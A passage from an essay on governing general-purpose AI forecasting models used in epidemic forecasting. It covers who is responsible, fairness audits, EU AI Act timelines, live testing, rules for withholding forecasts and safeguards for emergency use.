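A team at Amazon developed Chronos-2, Abdul Fatir Ansari runs it for RespiCast in a personal capacity, and ECDC combines its forecasts with others. A national agency may then act on the combined forecast. Suppose the forecasts are too low for one country and its hospitals run short. The developers, who may not have known that anyone was using the model there, have a reasonable excuse. So do the forecaster, who saw a good average score, and the agency, which saw only the ensemble.

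Boden and McKendrick write that it is unclear whether scientists or policymakers are responsible for judging if a model is good enough for policy. They add that policymakers may blame a bad outcome on social or economic factors when the model was at fault.

A sensible division of responsibility would depend on what each party can know and change. Developers should disclose the pretraining data, known weaknesses and any changes between versions. The forecasting team should test the model on local data and report when its accuracy falls. The agency should decide what the forecast is for and check the results in each place. It should also take final responsibility for acting on the forecast, because it can always choose not to.

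If a developer will not disclose whether the pretraining data included a past outbreak, a health agency should give little weight to a test on that outbreak and wait for results from live forecasts.

### What developers and researchers report

Developers often leave these questions to users. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes possible harm to society. In their checklist for LPTM, Kamarthi and Prakash call for care in assessing the ethics of decisions based on the predictions, removing sensitive information and ensuring fairness. They do not say who should do this, so in practice it falls to users.

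The LPTM paper also calls safeguards "not applicable" on the grounds that it does not focus on sensitive applications. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. LPTM was pretrained on records of eleven diseases and tested on influenza in the United States and Japan. The paper's conclusion names public health as a critical field in which misuse needs attention, including tests of fairness and data quality.

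The developers of another, smaller general model state in the same checklist that their work has no societal impact. Their main tests used electricity, traffic and weather data, so they may not have had health in mind. But their code is public, so anyone could use it to forecast hospital admissions. Under the checklist's instructions, authors should also consider the harm that wrong results could cause in ordinary use.

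These answers show that a health agency cannot take publication at a major conference as a sign that someone has checked a model for fairness, though they don't mean either model is unsafe.

*Machine Learning and Public Health* (Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab, 2025) reviewed 35 machine learning studies published between 2021 and early 2025 that used Dutch data or had authors at Dutch institutions. None systematically assessed whether its model produced unequal outcomes across groups, and 31 did not mention fairness at all. By contrast, 23 described their sampling and missing data in at least moderate detail, which the review attributes to established norms in biomedical research. If authors report what their field expects, health agencies could get more studies to report on fairness by routinely asking for results by group.

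The review is weaker evidence about epidemic forecasting. Only three of the studies forecast time series, and only two of the 35 models were in real use. Altamirano and colleagues took all 35 studies from the top 100 results of two Google Scholar searches, which returned 1,270 and 670 results, so they may have missed better work. Some researchers may also have tested for unequal outcomes without reporting it.

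### What the EU AI Act and WHO guidance require

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The list does not include epidemic forecasting. Its closest entries cover systems that assess whether a person is eligible for public services such as healthcare, set priorities for emergency dispatch, or triage emergency patients.

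A forecast of next week's admissions for a whole region does none of these things, so it is probably not high-risk. But the classification depends on the intended use. If a ministry built the same forecast into software that decided which patients qualified for treatment, that software could be high-risk.

The Act also has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general forecasting model probably does not qualify, because it performs essentially one task on many kinds of data.

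The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 (AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, and the delay is partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before they have to comply.

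WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health sets out six principles, including transparency, accountability and equity. The guidance is not binding, and an agency could endorse all six principles without knowing whether a forecast was good enough to use. Altamirano and colleagues criticise ethics guidance from WHO and UNESCO as too high-level to help researchers report bias. They also find that public health gets little attention in the AI Act.

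Other laws still matter. For example, data-protection law applies if a forecast uses personal records, and equality law may apply to decisions based on the forecast.

### A stated decision and scope

The agency should first write down which decision the forecast will guide and what limits apply to its use. A hospital network might approve a model for planning staffing up to two weeks ahead during influenza season, but not for closing schools or ranking districts.

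The EPIFORGE guidelines are a useful starting point. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents them as a 19-item checklist. They were developed with a panel of 46 people, including modellers and users of models, who rated how important it was to report each proposed item. Under the guidelines, authors should state the forecast's purpose, whether they made it in real time, and the source and weaknesses of its data. They should also discuss how well the results might apply to other populations.

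Completing the checklist takes little more than the time needed to write the answers. But EPIFORGE is a reporting standard, so a team could meet every item by accurately describing a poor forecast. No item requires a team to report accuracy by population group or mentions pretraining data, so an agency considering a general model should ask about both separately.

Pollett and colleagues accept that researchers may withhold a model's code if they fear people will use it as a "black box", without understanding its limits. A written scope is especially important for a general model because much of its appeal is that people can use it without knowing the disease. But the scope cannot stop a newspaper or another department from using the forecast for something else.

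### Live tests and saved data

Before acting on a general model, the agency should run it for at least one season alongside its current forecast and score both against a simple baseline. FluSight already does much of this, because teams submit forecasts before the outcome is known and CDC compares them with a baseline. The computing costs little. The main drawback is that, if the model turns out to be good, hospitals will have gone a winter without using its forecasts.

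A single season is also limited evidence. Forecasts for 50 states over four peak weeks give 200 results, but most of them concern the same wave. A model that does well in a mild winter may fail in a severe one.

The test should include the best model already available as well as a simple baseline. In Kamarthi and Prakash's tests on US influenza, LPTM had a root mean squared error of 0.79 after training on the flu data. An automatic version of ARIMA had an error of 2.14, and EpiFNP, a specialised influenza model, had 0.52. Switching to LPTM would have made forecasts less accurate for an agency already using EpiFNP, even though LPTM was much more accurate than that version of ARIMA.

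The agency should also save the data as they stood when it made each forecast. Bracher and Funk needed such saved copies, called data vintages, to trace an AI system's apparent advantage to later revisions of the data. Saving a table each week takes almost no effort, but recreating it later may be impossible. An archive does not help with a new disease until it has had time to grow, and it will not include infections that nobody reported.

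### Results by group and place

Tsai and colleagues tested the Google-Harvard COVID-19 model by group. They divided counties into quartiles by age, gender, income, race and population density, compared the model's percentage errors across quartiles, and found no major concerns. They used race and gender only to test the model, not to make its forecasts, so an agency could run the same test on a general model that receives only case counts. The agency should run the test itself or ask an outsider to, since the Google-Harvard developers were checking their own work.

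*Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* introduces a dashboard with a "fairness nutritional card" for each model. Officials can use it to see how a model's errors differ by race, ethnicity and urbanisation. A card for a general model would need only saved forecasts, reported cases and population data, so most of the cost would be analysts' time.

Such a card can go out of date quickly. The audit measured error as the square root of the loss. Error in small-town and rural counties was 12.4 per cent higher than in large metropolitan counties during the fourth phase of the pandemic, but 8.5 per cent lower during the sixth. The cards also describe counties rather than the groups themselves.

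Better data on individuals could help detect bias, but using them raises privacy questions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data for this purpose. Tests that use only the makeup of each county's population avoid most of these privacy questions.

An agency can approve a model for some places and not others. Suppose a general model reduces errors by 20 per cent in cities but increases them by 15 per cent in rural counties. The agency can use it in the cities and keep the current forecast elsewhere, so it doesn't have to deny cities a better forecast to treat both groups equally. It should make this choice for groups of similar counties, because one small county has too few results to show whether a model is better or did well by chance.

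### When to withhold a forecast

CDC already has parts of a rule for withholding forecasts. It warns readers when fewer than 80 per cent of hospitals have sent complete data, and it left some Massachusetts forecasts out of an evaluation because of poor data. A full rule would also specify what the agency will use in place of a withheld forecast.

A sudden change in reporting distorts a forecast more than steady undercounting does, so a fixed reporting threshold is a crude trigger. The agency should watch for unusual changes in reporting as well as low levels.

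Past performance can be a second trigger. Suppose the agency stops relying on a model in any state where the outcome has fallen outside its 95 per cent interval at least twice in eight weeks. If misses are independent, a model with correct intervals will trip this rule about 6 per cent of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^8 - 8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^7 \approx 0.06$$

If a model's intervals actually contain the outcome only 70 per cent of the time, the rule will flag it about 74 per cent of the time. The rule is useful, but with 50 states it would still flag about three good forecasts in a typical week. Misses tend to cluster in real epidemics, so the true rates would differ.

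Withholding a forecast does the most harm at the start of a wave, because forecasts often fail then and hospitals most need guidance. The agency could keep publishing the forecast with a clear warning, while basing its plans on corrected recent counts and a simple baseline with wide intervals.

The triggers for withholding a forecast should never depend on what the model predicts, because an official who can withhold any forecast that looks "implausible" could suppress every warning of a surge.

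### A named decision-maker and a record

One named official should decide whether to act on the forecast and have the authority to overrule it. RespiCast is a partial example. ECDC's list of contributors names the person who submits Chronos-2's forecasts, but not the officials in each country who act on them. Naming an official costs little money, but fear of blame may make that person too cautious. Naming one also achieves little if the official lacks the time or knowledge to question the model.

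The agency should then record each forecast, decision and outcome. Suppose a model's 0.9 quantile is 170 patients, a manager staffs 150 beds because nurses are scarce, and 160 patients arrive. Without a record, a reviewer might blame the forecast for the shortage of ten beds, even though planning for the quantile would have provided enough.

Altamirano and colleagues describe a national register of algorithms in the Netherlands that includes automated systems used in public-health surveillance. This register is a good start, but it does not record individual decisions. Boden and McKendrick propose a searchable archive of models used in policy, as well as ethics advisory groups to warn modellers of risks and oversee how officials use their advice.

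Keeping such records takes staff time, and officials may write defensively if they expect journalists or courts to read them. A record also cannot show what would have happened without the forecast, so it is weak evidence of whether a policy worked.

### Checks in an emergency

The strongest objection to these requirements is that they could delay help. If hospital admissions double every week, a two-week delay lets them grow from 100 to 400 a week. An agency that insisted on a full season of testing during a new pandemic could finish after the worst was over.

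However, delaying a general model does not have to delay the response. The agency can still act on recent counts, a simple baseline or an existing ensemble, so it loses only the improvement that the new model would have brought. It can also do much of the work in advance:

| Check | Before an outbreak | During an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and scope | List permitted uses and the cost of each error | Adapt them to the new disease |
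| Live test | Test on seasonal diseases | Compare with the baseline every week |
| Data vintages | Set up automatic saving | Measure the new reporting delays |
| Groups and places | Choose the groups and collect population data | Measure errors and look for undercounting |
| Withholding | Set the triggers and the replacement forecast | Apply and adjust the triggers |
| Decision-maker | Name an official and a deputy | Decide whether to act |
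| Record | Prepare a short form | Fill it in after each decision |

Advance tests have limits, since a model that forecasts influenza well may fail on a disease with a longer incubation period or different contact patterns. If the developers release a new version, the agency should repeat the tests or keep using the version it tested.

For a new disease, the agency should first use the model for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as moving staff or preparing spare beds. If a wrong forecast leads a hospital to call in ten extra nurses, the hospital can send them home the next day. Pupils cannot easily recover two weeks of missed school, so closures need stronger evidence, including another source's estimate of their effect.

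Emergency approval should also expire, perhaps after four weeks, unless the named official renews it after reviewing the latest results. Otherwise a model adopted in a hurry could remain in use for years without passing the tests the agency skipped.
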